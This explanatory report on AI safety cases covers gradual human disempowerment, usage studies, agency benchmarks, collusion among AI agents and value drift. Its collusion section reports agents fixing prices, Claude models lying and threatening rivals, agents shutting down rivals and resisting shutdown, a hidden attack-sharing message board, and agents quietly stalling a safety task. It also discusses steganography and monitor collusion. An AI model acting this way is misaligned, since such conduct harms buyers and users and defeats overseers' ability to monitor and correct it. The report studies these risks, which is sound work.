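Kulveit replies that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI carries out what humanity would want on careful reflection, he agrees that the problem goes away. If it means that AI does roughly what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well, he thinks the argument still holds. He expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution's interests, which may differ from those of the people nominally running it. For example, British officials do many things in the king's name, though he has little say in them. The comparison shows that formal authority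 can become empty, but it is weaker evidence that this can happen quietly, because English kings lost much of their power through war and revolution.

One of Kulveit's co-authors gives a different reply, about collective action. If several countries in an arms race each had a perfectly loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race, but they might also compete to make binding threats first, or advise the weaker countries to reject a complicated power-sharing deal that could leave them with nothing. The co-author isn't certain of this, and says the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together. A developer could not answer that empirical question by testing its own model for loyalty.

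Advice also helps only if people are willing to hear it. Davidson himself builds a stronger version of the theory, which he found more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete, and their AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. People come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the loss of human control, so vendors supply them. People who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. Davidson doubts that this intermediate level of misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment for years. They would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be a more familiar kind of AI takeover.

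Davidson and Kulveit also differ on whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. Davidson thinks refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, and he compares some human decision-making to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The disagreement affects what researchers should measure, because a transfer of power to AI that left everyone healthier and safer would lower an index of human influence but raise an index of human welfare.

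### Whether ownership and votes would preserve influence

People would still own capital even if they earned no wages. Davidson argues that if AI systems also earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among them might drive those wages down to the cost of running the computers. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people. Davidson makes a similar argument about culture: AI might produce nearly everything people read and watch, but people with money would still decide what to pay for, and anyone AI exploited would visibly do badly and lose status.

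Kulveit replies that the state enforces both property and taxation, so people would rely more heavily on the institution whose incentives had just changed. Davidson asks why they would rely on it more than they do now, since property already depends entirely on the state. A co-author answers that wages limit the damage today, because someone who loses their savings can still work, while a person with no way to earn may starve. This seems right for most people, but the threat is smaller for the very rich, who could probably protect their property for longer.

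Kulveit objects that Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. People with almost no money can already influence what billionaires believe by running anonymous social media accounts. If AI produced most culture, it could change what consumers wanted to buy. Davidson answers that humans would own the AI. But the owners might tell it to make money, as many owners of media companies do now.

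Most of this exchange concerns whether a small elite would keep its power. Davidson accepts that AI could strongly concentrate wealth, and that a state might stop prioritising its citizens without a coup. For a safety case, the difference between that outcome and the disempowerment of all humans is smaller than it looks, because both would severely harm most of the population and a developer would find it equally hard to test for either.

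### Whether people would notice and reverse it

Davidson argues that gradual change gives people time to respond. In an AI takeover or a coup, the danger may become obvious only when it is too late, and a powerful opponent would resist any correction. Societies could study a slower process as it unfolded, with help from better AI than exists today. If everyone really were about to lose power, everyone would also have an extremely strong incentive to prevent it. He concludes that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

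Kulveit's co-authors reply that noticing a problem is often not enough. A chief executive can close a department that is doing harm, but if every competitor does the same harmful thing to survive, closing it hurts the company and the harm continues. Politicians already tolerate systems with plainly bad results because their careers depend on those systems. One co-author adds that leaders might knowingly accept a deal in which they are rich and powerful for a century before their AI takes over. Each leader who accepted would pressure others to accept too, because those who refused would fall behind. Even if they all wanted to cooperate, they would still have to agree on how to divide the benefits.

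Neither side has much direct evidence. The objection is strongest for effects that are easy to notice and reverse, such as a bad AI system in a benefits office, and weaker for the loss of skills and institutions that take decades to rebuild. It also assumes that someone is tracking these effects. A government can't respond early to a fall in its citizens' influence if the first clear sign is that its attempts to restore that influence fail.

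### Why tests of one model cannot settle the question

In the example of the state that stops taxing wages, every AI system could pass every test for deception, sabotage and political bias. Even these perfect results would not show whether the country was heading for disempowerment.

Responsibility is also spread across the companies that sell interchangeable models and the employers, ministries and voters who decide, often years after release, how to use them. Developers cannot test in advance what others will decide, such as whether parliament will tax the profits.

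Timing is a problem even when one model influences one person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a system that can only give advice. Checking before launch that no single answer could do much harm is not enough, because the system's influence depends on how closely its user checks its answers, and good answers make people check less. A user who accepts every suggestion has in effect let the model act for them, even though it may be the same model as one whose user accepts only one suggestion in ten.

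Studying how people use AI after release can avoid some of these difficulties. It can reveal changes in behaviour that pre-release tests would miss, though each study usually covers one company's customers.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

The largest study so far is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers asked how often a conversation might lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call all three "situational disempowerment". Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked with Kulveit on the theory.

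A conversation rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. One AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. Confirming a user's belief in a government plot would count as severe potential for reality distortion. A user who systematically left moral judgements to Claude would be rated severe for value judgement distortion, and one who left it many decisions across their life would be rated severe for action distortion. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

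| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. It was also more common when users seemed vulnerable, were emotionally attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

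The rates for severe cases are probably less reliable than the others. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with people's, more than 95 per cent were within one level of each other, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a moderate case as severe would count as agreement. Moderate potential for action distortion is about 50 times as common as severe, so mistakenly rating 2 per cent of the moderate cases as severe would roughly double the severe rate. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

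The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 per cent, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it. The researchers found no confirmed distortion of value judgements, but they could detect such harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. They think the figures are probably a lower bound.

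#### User ratings and the trend over time

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than unrated ones. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. People talked more about high-risk subjects, which explains part of the increase, but the share also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models. It may also reflect changes in who gave feedback or a greater willingness to discuss personal problems, and the researchers could not separate these explanations.

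Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average on all three scales. Their ratings were below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. But users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs rated the conversations favourably, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

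This matters for the theory because developers use people's preferences to train their models. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest didn't make such replies much more or less common, so the training signal neither strongly encouraged nor corrected the behaviour. The ratings modestly support the idea that consumer choice might fail to protect people's influence, at least when the harm appears later than the pleasure.

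#### How far the study is from a loss of influence across society

Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything they measured. Their definition of situational disempowerment deliberately leaves out whether the world matches a person's values. For example, an accountant who loses her job to AI, understands why, and looks for another in a way that fits her values is not situationally disempowered. If millions of people were in her position, the study's rates might not change.

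The screening stage widens the gap. Software development accounted for about 40 per cent of the conversations and had very little disempowerment potential on the study's scales. But a programmer who hands routine work to Claude takes part in the kind of replacement that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The study was designed to find harm to users, while much of the harm in their theory would come from ordinary, successful use.

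The researchers propose one link between the two. Before AI competes with people on its own, teams of people and AI will compete with people who work without it. If AI distorts what those teams produce, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values. Researchers could test part of this by comparing what teams with and without AI produce, and asking their members weeks later whether the work expressed what they believed. The study did not do this, nor did it follow users from one conversation to the next.

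### A benchmark of support for human agency

Developers can at least test whether a model encourages people to think for themselves. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. They chose six behaviours that they think support it, and tested 25 models on 500 simulated requests for each. A separate AI model started each answer at ten points and deducted points for specified faults. The average scores, converted to percentages, were low to moderate:

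| Behaviour | What the model should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2 |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement without being asked | 39.6 |
| Defer important decisions | Decline to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2 |
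| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving the answer | 33.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become a partner or personal adviser | 33.0 |

More capable models did not reliably score higher. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 per cent on maintaining social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 per cent. Anthropic's models had the best results overall but the worst on avoiding value manipulation. xAI's models did best at correcting misinformation and worst at leaving important decisions to the user. Developers can use scores like these to make decisions. For example, a sudden drop between versions would be a reason to check what changed in training.

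Setting a pass mark would be much harder. When 468 people judged a sample of 900 answers, they agreed only weakly with one another, and the AI judge matched the average human score better than individual people did. Some of the disagreement is probably about agency itself. An expert who asks for a quick answer may not want a clarifying question, and Davidson might prefer a wise model to make more decisions. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or an objective measure of agency.

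The tests are also all in English and written by AI, and each consists of a single exchange, so they can't show whether a person becomes more dependent on AI over a year. They are even further from measuring people's influence over institutions, since a model could score 100 per cent on every behaviour and still replace most of a country's civil servants.

### Economic and political indicators

Duvenaud has described the Gradual Disempowerment Index, which aims to track how much agency people are losing, but he says this area of research is still at an early stage. Another project he describes would train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, and check how well they predict what happened next. If this worked, researchers could use similar methods to forecast how policies would affect human influence. It would be hard to know how far to trust these forecasts,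 because the training data would not cover any period when machines could replace most human work.

The premises of the theory also suggest some indicators that governments could collect:

| Indicator | What it would capture | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wages as a share of national income | How far the economy depends on paying people | Who decides what the economy produces |
| Taxes on wages as a share of revenue | How far the state depends on workers for money | Whether elections still constrain the government |
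| How often officials change or reject AI recommendations | Whether human approval has become a formality | Whether they agree because the advice is good |
| How many people own most AI companies and computing power | Whether a small group gains most of the wealth | Whether the owners still control what their AI does |
| How well a public agency works during a week without AI | Whether people could take back its work | Whether the government would ever choose to do so |

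The first two are close to figures that many countries already publish, but they also change for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as trade, tax reform and the strength of unions. Data on officials' decisions would be more specific. If staff in a benefits office rejected 10 per cent of AI recommendations one year and 0.1 per cent five years later, an auditor could examine a sample to see whether the advice had improved or people had stopped reading it.

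The week without AI comes closest to testing whether a loss could be reversed. A tax office could run the exercise every year and record which services failed, much as hospitals practise for power cuts. A bad result would give the office a reason to keep more trained staff, at a cost it could estimate. But the exercise would cover only one office, and a country where every office passed could still have lost much of its influence to companies, foreign governments or a few rich owners.

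## Collusion between AI systems

Collusion is easier to study than gradual disempowerment. Researchers can put several AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) into one environment and see within hours whether they collude. It is much harder to know how far the result applies to other agents and settings.

Coordination counts as collusion only if it goes against the interests of the people the systems serve or of third parties. Ten agents that divide up a programming job are not colluding, because their user wants them to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguished collusion from miscoordination and conflict in its 2025 report on multi-agent risks. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal get in each other's way, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals harm each other. Colluding agents cooperate successfully, but when people wanted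 them to compete or act independently.

### Three forms of collusion

The most familiar form of collusion is explicit agreement, in which agents exchange messages and settle on a plan. For example, sellers might agree on a minimum price. Anyone who reads the messages can see what happened.

In hidden communication, agents exchange information through a channel that their operators don't know about or can't interpret. For example, a model might encode a message in text that looks ordinary (steganography). Researchers may have to find the channel before they can tell that the agents are coordinating.

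Agents that are copies of one model or had similar training can also coordinate without communicating. If a monitor is a copy of the model it watches, it may approve a harmful action because it judges the action the same way. Whether this counts as collusion is debatable. Competition law in most countries, for example, forbids companies from agreeing on prices but not from arriving at the same price independently.

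The distinction between collusion and shared mistakes matters less for a safety case. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 task out of 100, and a monitor misses 1 harmful action in 20. If their mistakes are independent, harm goes undetected in 1 task out of 2,000. If the monitor misses exactly the actions that the model wrongly considers acceptable, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100, whether or not the two systems communicated.

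### Price-setting agents

Suppose three shops sell the same product, which costs each of them $10 wholesale. Each round, 100 buyers will pay up to $16 and always choose the cheapest shop. Economists call this a Bertrand game. If all three shops charge $16, they split a profit of $600 a round, $200 each. A shop that cuts its price to $15.99 wins every buyer and makes $599 that round. If the others then cut their prices to $10 for good, it makes nothing in later rounds.

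Keeping the price high therefore pays if the shops expect at least three rounds and don't know which will be the last. With eight shops, each makes only $75 a round, and it takes eight rounds for keeping the price high to pay. So price-fixing should get harder as the number of sellers grows, and harder still if they cannot talk.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which between three and eight AI agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

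The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because shops in fierce competition would also charge the same amount, close to $10. A matched price well above $10 would be more convincing, but Anthropic doesn't give the price. In both versions, the agents served the sellers they worked for, and any harm fell on the buyers. Each agent would have passed a test of whether it followed its instructions.

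### Why tests of single models miss it

An agent's behaviour depends partly on the other agents present. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire, in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option. Some agents also had facts of their own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, but nobody could have worked out the group scores from that result. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 trials, while groups running the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent.

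The number of agents matters too. When Anthropic had teams of agents build a computer game, a smaller proportion of their code changes reached the shared version as the teams grew from 10 agents to 80. The drop was steep for two older models.

Letting agents communicate can help or harm. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system with limited capacity and could not communicate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. A shared forum might have prevented that, but the private channel in the pricing game led directly to price-fixing. A developer therefore can't make agents safe with a general rule for or against communication.

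Testers who try to cover every combination of models soon run out of time. If there are 20 models on the market, there are 210 possible pairs and 42,504 possible groups of five, counting those that include copies of the same model. If each group of five might have a private channel, a public one or none, there are 127,512 cases to test for each task.

Random sampling can reduce the work. If testers picked 300 of those cases at random and found no collusion, they could be about 95 per cent confident that it occurs in at most roughly 1 case in 100. But a developer doesn't know which models its customers will combine with its own, and some of those models don't exist yet. And if businesses ran millions of groups, a rate just below 1 in 100 could still mean tens of thousands of groups colluding.

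Copies of one model pose a further problem because they tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. But similarity does not always help them cooperate. Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody betrays anyone. Although they could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once, which lowered their rewards.

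In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that a group of agents often lacks the safety properties of its members. Anderson cites newer research by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that agents can resist human correction as a group even when each one accepts it individually. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the underlying model did alone.

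### Existing measurements

Few developers publish tests of how their models behave in groups. According to Anderson, system cards, the documents companies release with new models, contained only two examples by August 2026: a set of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

In Vending Bench Arena, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. It left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. At least one kind of collusion can therefore be measured well enough to help a developer decide how to train its next model.

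The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further by treating collusion as one of the most serious risks. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in July 2025, assesses 18 models and includes collusion as one of seven risk areas. In the collusion task, several agents work together to defraud targets of money or sensitive information, using methods such as impersonation.

The laboratory places each model in a green, yellow or red zone for each area of risk. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone has crossed an early-warning line and needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk. No model reached the red zone in any area, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

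For collusion, the laboratory entered "N/A" instead of a colour. It classes collusion as a systemic risk, and explains that nobody can assess such a risk from the relationship between a model's capability and the danger alone. This fits the evidence that group behaviour depends on more than the model. The laboratory also found that newer models scored gradually lower on collusion safety. But without a line between the zones, even a steep decline would not require a developer to act, so in practice collusion remained close to an unmeasured hazard even though it had a score.

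A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), kept collusion in the overall list of risks but reported new work only on five other areas. Some of that work is relevant to how agents influence one another. The researchers measured how far one model could shift another's opinions, and a countermeasure reduced the shift by up to 62 per cent. They also studied agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that taking part did not seem to make them less safe.

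Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) reported a similarly reassuring result, that misaligned ideas spreading from agent to agent are currently easy to counter. Anderson suggests that this might be partly because the ideas that would spread among real agents are hard to simulate. If so, the result is better evidence about artificial examples than about the groups of agents that companies now run.

### Anthropic's claim of "limited opportunity for collusion"

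Anthropic uses Claude models to grade, score and monitor other Claude models during training and testing. The graders might in principle cooperate with the model they are assessing to hide its misalignment. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic addressed this under the heading "Limited opportunity for collusion" and judged it unlikely. It gave three grounds and disclosed a weakness in each:

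| Ground | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Researchers spent tens of hours reading records from key settings and saw no warning signs of deliberate score tampering | They read only a handful of records from SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage |
| Small tests gave a monitor a reason to overlook another copy's bad behaviour, and nothing concerning happened | Another Claude model did most of the grading |
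| Claude Opus 4.6 showed effectively no bias towards its own work when grading | Researchers told the model that the work was its own, which Anthropic doesn't do in real use |

The heading refers to opportunity, but the grounds are mainly about what the models did when they had an opportunity to collude. Anthropic itself wrote that its extensive use of Claude as a grader "could create the potential for collusion". The manual reading is the best of the three grounds, because people did it and chose a substantial minority of the records without relying on a model's scores. The small tests are partly circular, because if Claude models did cover for one another, a Claude grader might also have covered for the monitor.

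Anthropic also tested for hidden communication by replacing Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning with a paraphrase. The model solved mathematics problems just as well, which suggests that it was not storing information in its exact choice of words. From this and other tests, Anthropic concluded that the model probably could not secretly send complex plans to other copies. The paraphrase test covered only mathematics, though, and it would not show whether copies make the same lenient judgement without communicating.

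The claim is also limited to Claude models that assess Claude Opus 4.6, and to cooperation to hide "coherent misalignment", meaning harmful goals that a model pursues consistently across many situations. It does not cover agents that work together on a task or deal with other companies' models. Anderson argues that something in a shared environment can make many copies of a model go wrong together without any such goal, and that a safety case based on the absence of stable harmful goals would miss this.

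Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different family of models. In August, Anthropic mainly used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 to monitor its internal use of AI, according to Mowshowitz, and researchers reviewed about 50 of the most concerning records a week by hand.

### The multi-agent episodes of August 2026

Anthropic's August risk report disclosed two episodes in which groups of agents behaved in ways nobody intended. The Chinese news article *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (凤凰网, 2026) describes both.

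#### Agents that stopped their rivals

Anthropic assigned several Mythos 5 agents to solve mathematics problems independently but accidentally placed them in an environment where they shared files, tools and a limited allowance for using other software. The agents began shutting down other agents that used the same resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Anthropic regarded this as destructive action in pursuit of a goal that people had set.

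This was conflict rather than collusion, but it is weak evidence against collusion because the sellers in the pricing game also had opposing interests and still fixed prices. Agents may compete or cooperate depending on which seems more likely to get their task done.

Anthropic tested similar behaviour in an experiment published a day before the risk report. It gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, but told each to use a different programming language and did not mention the others. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and started to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some, one copy had first locked out the others.

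In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents called a truce by agreeing to hold a contest between their versions of the program, and the losers gave up the task their instructions had set. This was clearly an improvement on the sabotage, but it comes closer to the definition of collusion, because the agents agreed among themselves, without their users' consent, to set aside what the users had asked for. Anthropic also reports truces in which the agents asked a human to intervene, which avoids this problem.

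#### Doubts in a shared notebook

In the other episode, Anthropic asked a group of agents to look for training data that would make a model misaligned and that human reviewers would probably not flag. The agents could act on their own and had a shared notebook for coordinating. One agent wrote in the notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring. Others then took the same position, and according to 凤凰网 the whole group refused the task. Mowshowitz describes the refusals as partial, since Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones.

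Three days passed before a person noticed that work was going slowly and found the explanation in the notebook. Anthropic called the episode concerning and warned that such behaviour could cause more serious problems if it became widespread.

Whether this was collusion depends on which part of the definition matters more. The agents coordinated and held up safety research that Anthropic wanted. But they used a channel the company had given them and wrote their reasons where staff could read them. They also objected to a task that could do harm if misused. Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic really wants Claude to go along with such a request, and thinks the main failure was probably in the company's process. He still considers it dangerous for a model to hold back without telling anyone.

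Collusion between AI systems is probably best described as an attitude spreading through a group. This can be harmless or even useful when the attitude is a reasonable scruple, but a willingness to cheat could spread the same way. A safety case would have to address it either way, because a developer relying on ten agents for independent judgements might be getting one judgement repeated ten times.

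#### Clearer cases of collusion

Agents in two sets of security tests came much closer to collusion. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board and used it to share attack methods. They began to call themselves a "swarm", and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. In separate tests by AISI, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Anderson classes both cases as collusion because the testers had meant the agents to be independent.

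It is less certain that the group made OpenAI's agents behave worse. An agent probably found the message board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models with weakened refusals, so the incident is limited evidence about ordinary use. But the board gave agents methods they might not have found alone.

OpenAI believes that training agents to take direction from other agents made them more likely to defer to the group. The opposite approach has risks too. One of Anthropic's explanations for the cartels in Vending Bench Arena was that Claude had been trained to resist hostile agents.

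#### Whether any evaluation had predicted them

The collusion tests in Anthropic's February report could not have predicted either of its own episodes, because they examined whether a Claude grader or monitor would favour another Claude model, and neither episode involved a grader or monitor. The experiment with three programming languages reproduced the kind of sabotage seen between the mathematics agents, but Anthropic designed it after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Even so, the 98 per cent truce rate would have been a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaved when agents had to share a limited allowance.

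These episodes do not seem to have led Anthropic to change its overall risk rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating for misalignment. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of AISI's tests when it published its report. The post also points out that two of the report's eight pathways, backdoors in code and poisoned training data, could let a current model coordinate with a future one. None of the eight specifically covers models that coordinate while running at the same time.

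Written threat models had described the risk better than tests had. As Anderson notes, the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report warned that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". That was a good description of what could go wrong in the Hugging Face incident the following year, but it was too general for OpenAI to use in deciding which of its test runs to stop.

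## Value drift in models and in the people who use them

The term "value drift" covers at least three kinds of change. A model can depart from its instructions during a long task or conversation. A new generation of models can have different values from the last, sometimes because developers trained it on text that earlier models had written. And people who use AI can come to care about different things. Measuring these changes requires choosing a baseline, and moving away from that baseline can sometimes be an improvement.

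| Where values change | Possible baseline | Why the choice is hard |
|---|---|---|
| In one model during a long task | The instructions it received at the start | The instructions may be vague or bad, or the user may change them |
| Between generations of models | The previous model, or a fixed standard | Developers change models on purpose, and the previous model may have had the same fault |
| In people | Their own earlier values, or those of similar people who don't use AI | People's values change anyway, and non-users also read what AI writes |

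### Drift during a task or conversation

Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether AI agents keep to a goal in a simulated stock market. Each agent managed a fund over many steps and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. It couldn't do both, and news items and stakeholder messages pushed it towards the goal it hadn't been given. All the agents drifted more when the task was long and the pressure was strong. One cause seemed to be that they increasingly copied patterns in the record of the task as it grew.

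Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They scored drift at each step as follows:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that conflict with it) ÷ total budget

The score is the share of an agent's money that is in the wrong stocks, so an agent with $20 of every $100 in them scores 0.2. Over 30 steps under pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very close to zero.

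The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had other models take over its portfolio. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini had to pursue a temporary goal for 32 steps and then switch goals. Another model took over ten steps after the switch. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps. Other models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held.

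A developer that tests a model only on fresh tasks would miss this weakness. In ordinary use, a company might start a project with a cheap model and hand it to a better one, or upgrade its model halfway through. The better model's results on fresh tasks would then be a poor guide to how it handles work that another model started.

Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't say that the budget included stocks the fund already held, and stopped drifting when the prompt made this clear. A second environment, an emergency room, shows a more basic problem with the baseline. The agents were instructed to give priority to insured patients, and moving sicker patients ahead of them counted as drift. An agent that did this would be disobeying its instructions, but many people would prefer its values to the ones in those instructions.

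An agent can also change too little. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The researchers warn that agents that resist drift may also be harder to correct.

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), researchers gave simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international poll, and compared each one's values in its first two conversations with its values over its whole history. By the stricter of two measures, 1.9 per cent drifted when GPT-4o played them and 6.4 per cent when a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, did. Yet the mix of values across the simulated population was systematically distorted. Both results are possible because, as the title suggests, a simulated person can depart from its assigned profile in the first conversations,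 which serve as the baseline for measuring drift.

Short tests may also miss behaviour that takes time to appear. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites work by Anthropic suggesting that models can behave more harmfully after repeated prompts that encourage self-reflection or emotional exchanges. Researchers have started to build longer tests, such as *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes of persona in long coding sessions. They can therefore nearly measure drift within a task, at least when the task has clear instructions. A developer can run such tests before release and delay a model that does badly.

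### Traits that pass from one model to the next

Developers often train new models on text written by older ones. For example, Anthropic based some of its training examples for Claude Mythos Preview on transcripts from previous models, according to its April 2026 risk update. A new model could copy bad habits that are visible in the text, such as flattery. Less obviously, it might also pick up an older model's traits from text that seems unrelated to them.

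Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats.
2. They have it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. They train a "student" model on those numbers, which never mention cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal. Sometimes it names cats, and it may even start making cat puns.

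In a similar experiment with owls, the preference passed to the student even though researchers had filtered out references associated with owls. Qureshi, writing about Owain Evans's research, reports that the effect was strongest when teacher and student came from the same base model. Giving the teacher a new preference seems to slightly change how it produces numbers, and a similar model that learns to produce those numbers partly acquires the preference too.

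If harmful values can spread in this way, a developer can't rely on reading the training data to find them. But it is unclear how common the effect is outside these experiments. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of parameters added to the model and leaving the rest unchanged. If that is right, developers who train whole models may have less to worry about. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so the 2026 paper concentrates on open models.

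Comparing a model with its predecessor, a natural way to look for inherited traits, can't reveal a fault that both share. In April Anthropic disclosed that, because of a technical error in training Mythos Preview, the software that assigns rewards had access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. Developers try to avoid this because a model might learn to write whatever reasoning earns a reward. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6, so a comparison of the two models might show no change even if both had become less candid.

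Comparing a model with its predecessor can also flag changes that the developer wanted. Anthropic altered the training of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to give them traits such as honesty, warmth and intellectual curiosity, so it intended their behaviour to change.

### Changes in what people value

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop between models and their users. Models learn people's beliefs from human text and repeat them in their answers. People absorb the answers and write more text, which developers use to train the next models. The researchers hypothesize that this loop reduces the diversity of opinion and could eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs.

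They tested it with simulations and with records of how people used GPT models. In the records, diversity fell suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower, which the researchers consider the first real-world evidence of the loop. A new version may also attract different users or prompt them to ask about different things, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out the mechanism.

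The harm in this hypothesis is that people's values stop changing when they should continue to develop, which is almost the opposite of drift. A survey that measured only how far opinions had moved since last year could find them very stable while the loop was causing this harm. Researchers would also have to measure how much people disagree and whether they still change their minds when they hear good arguments.

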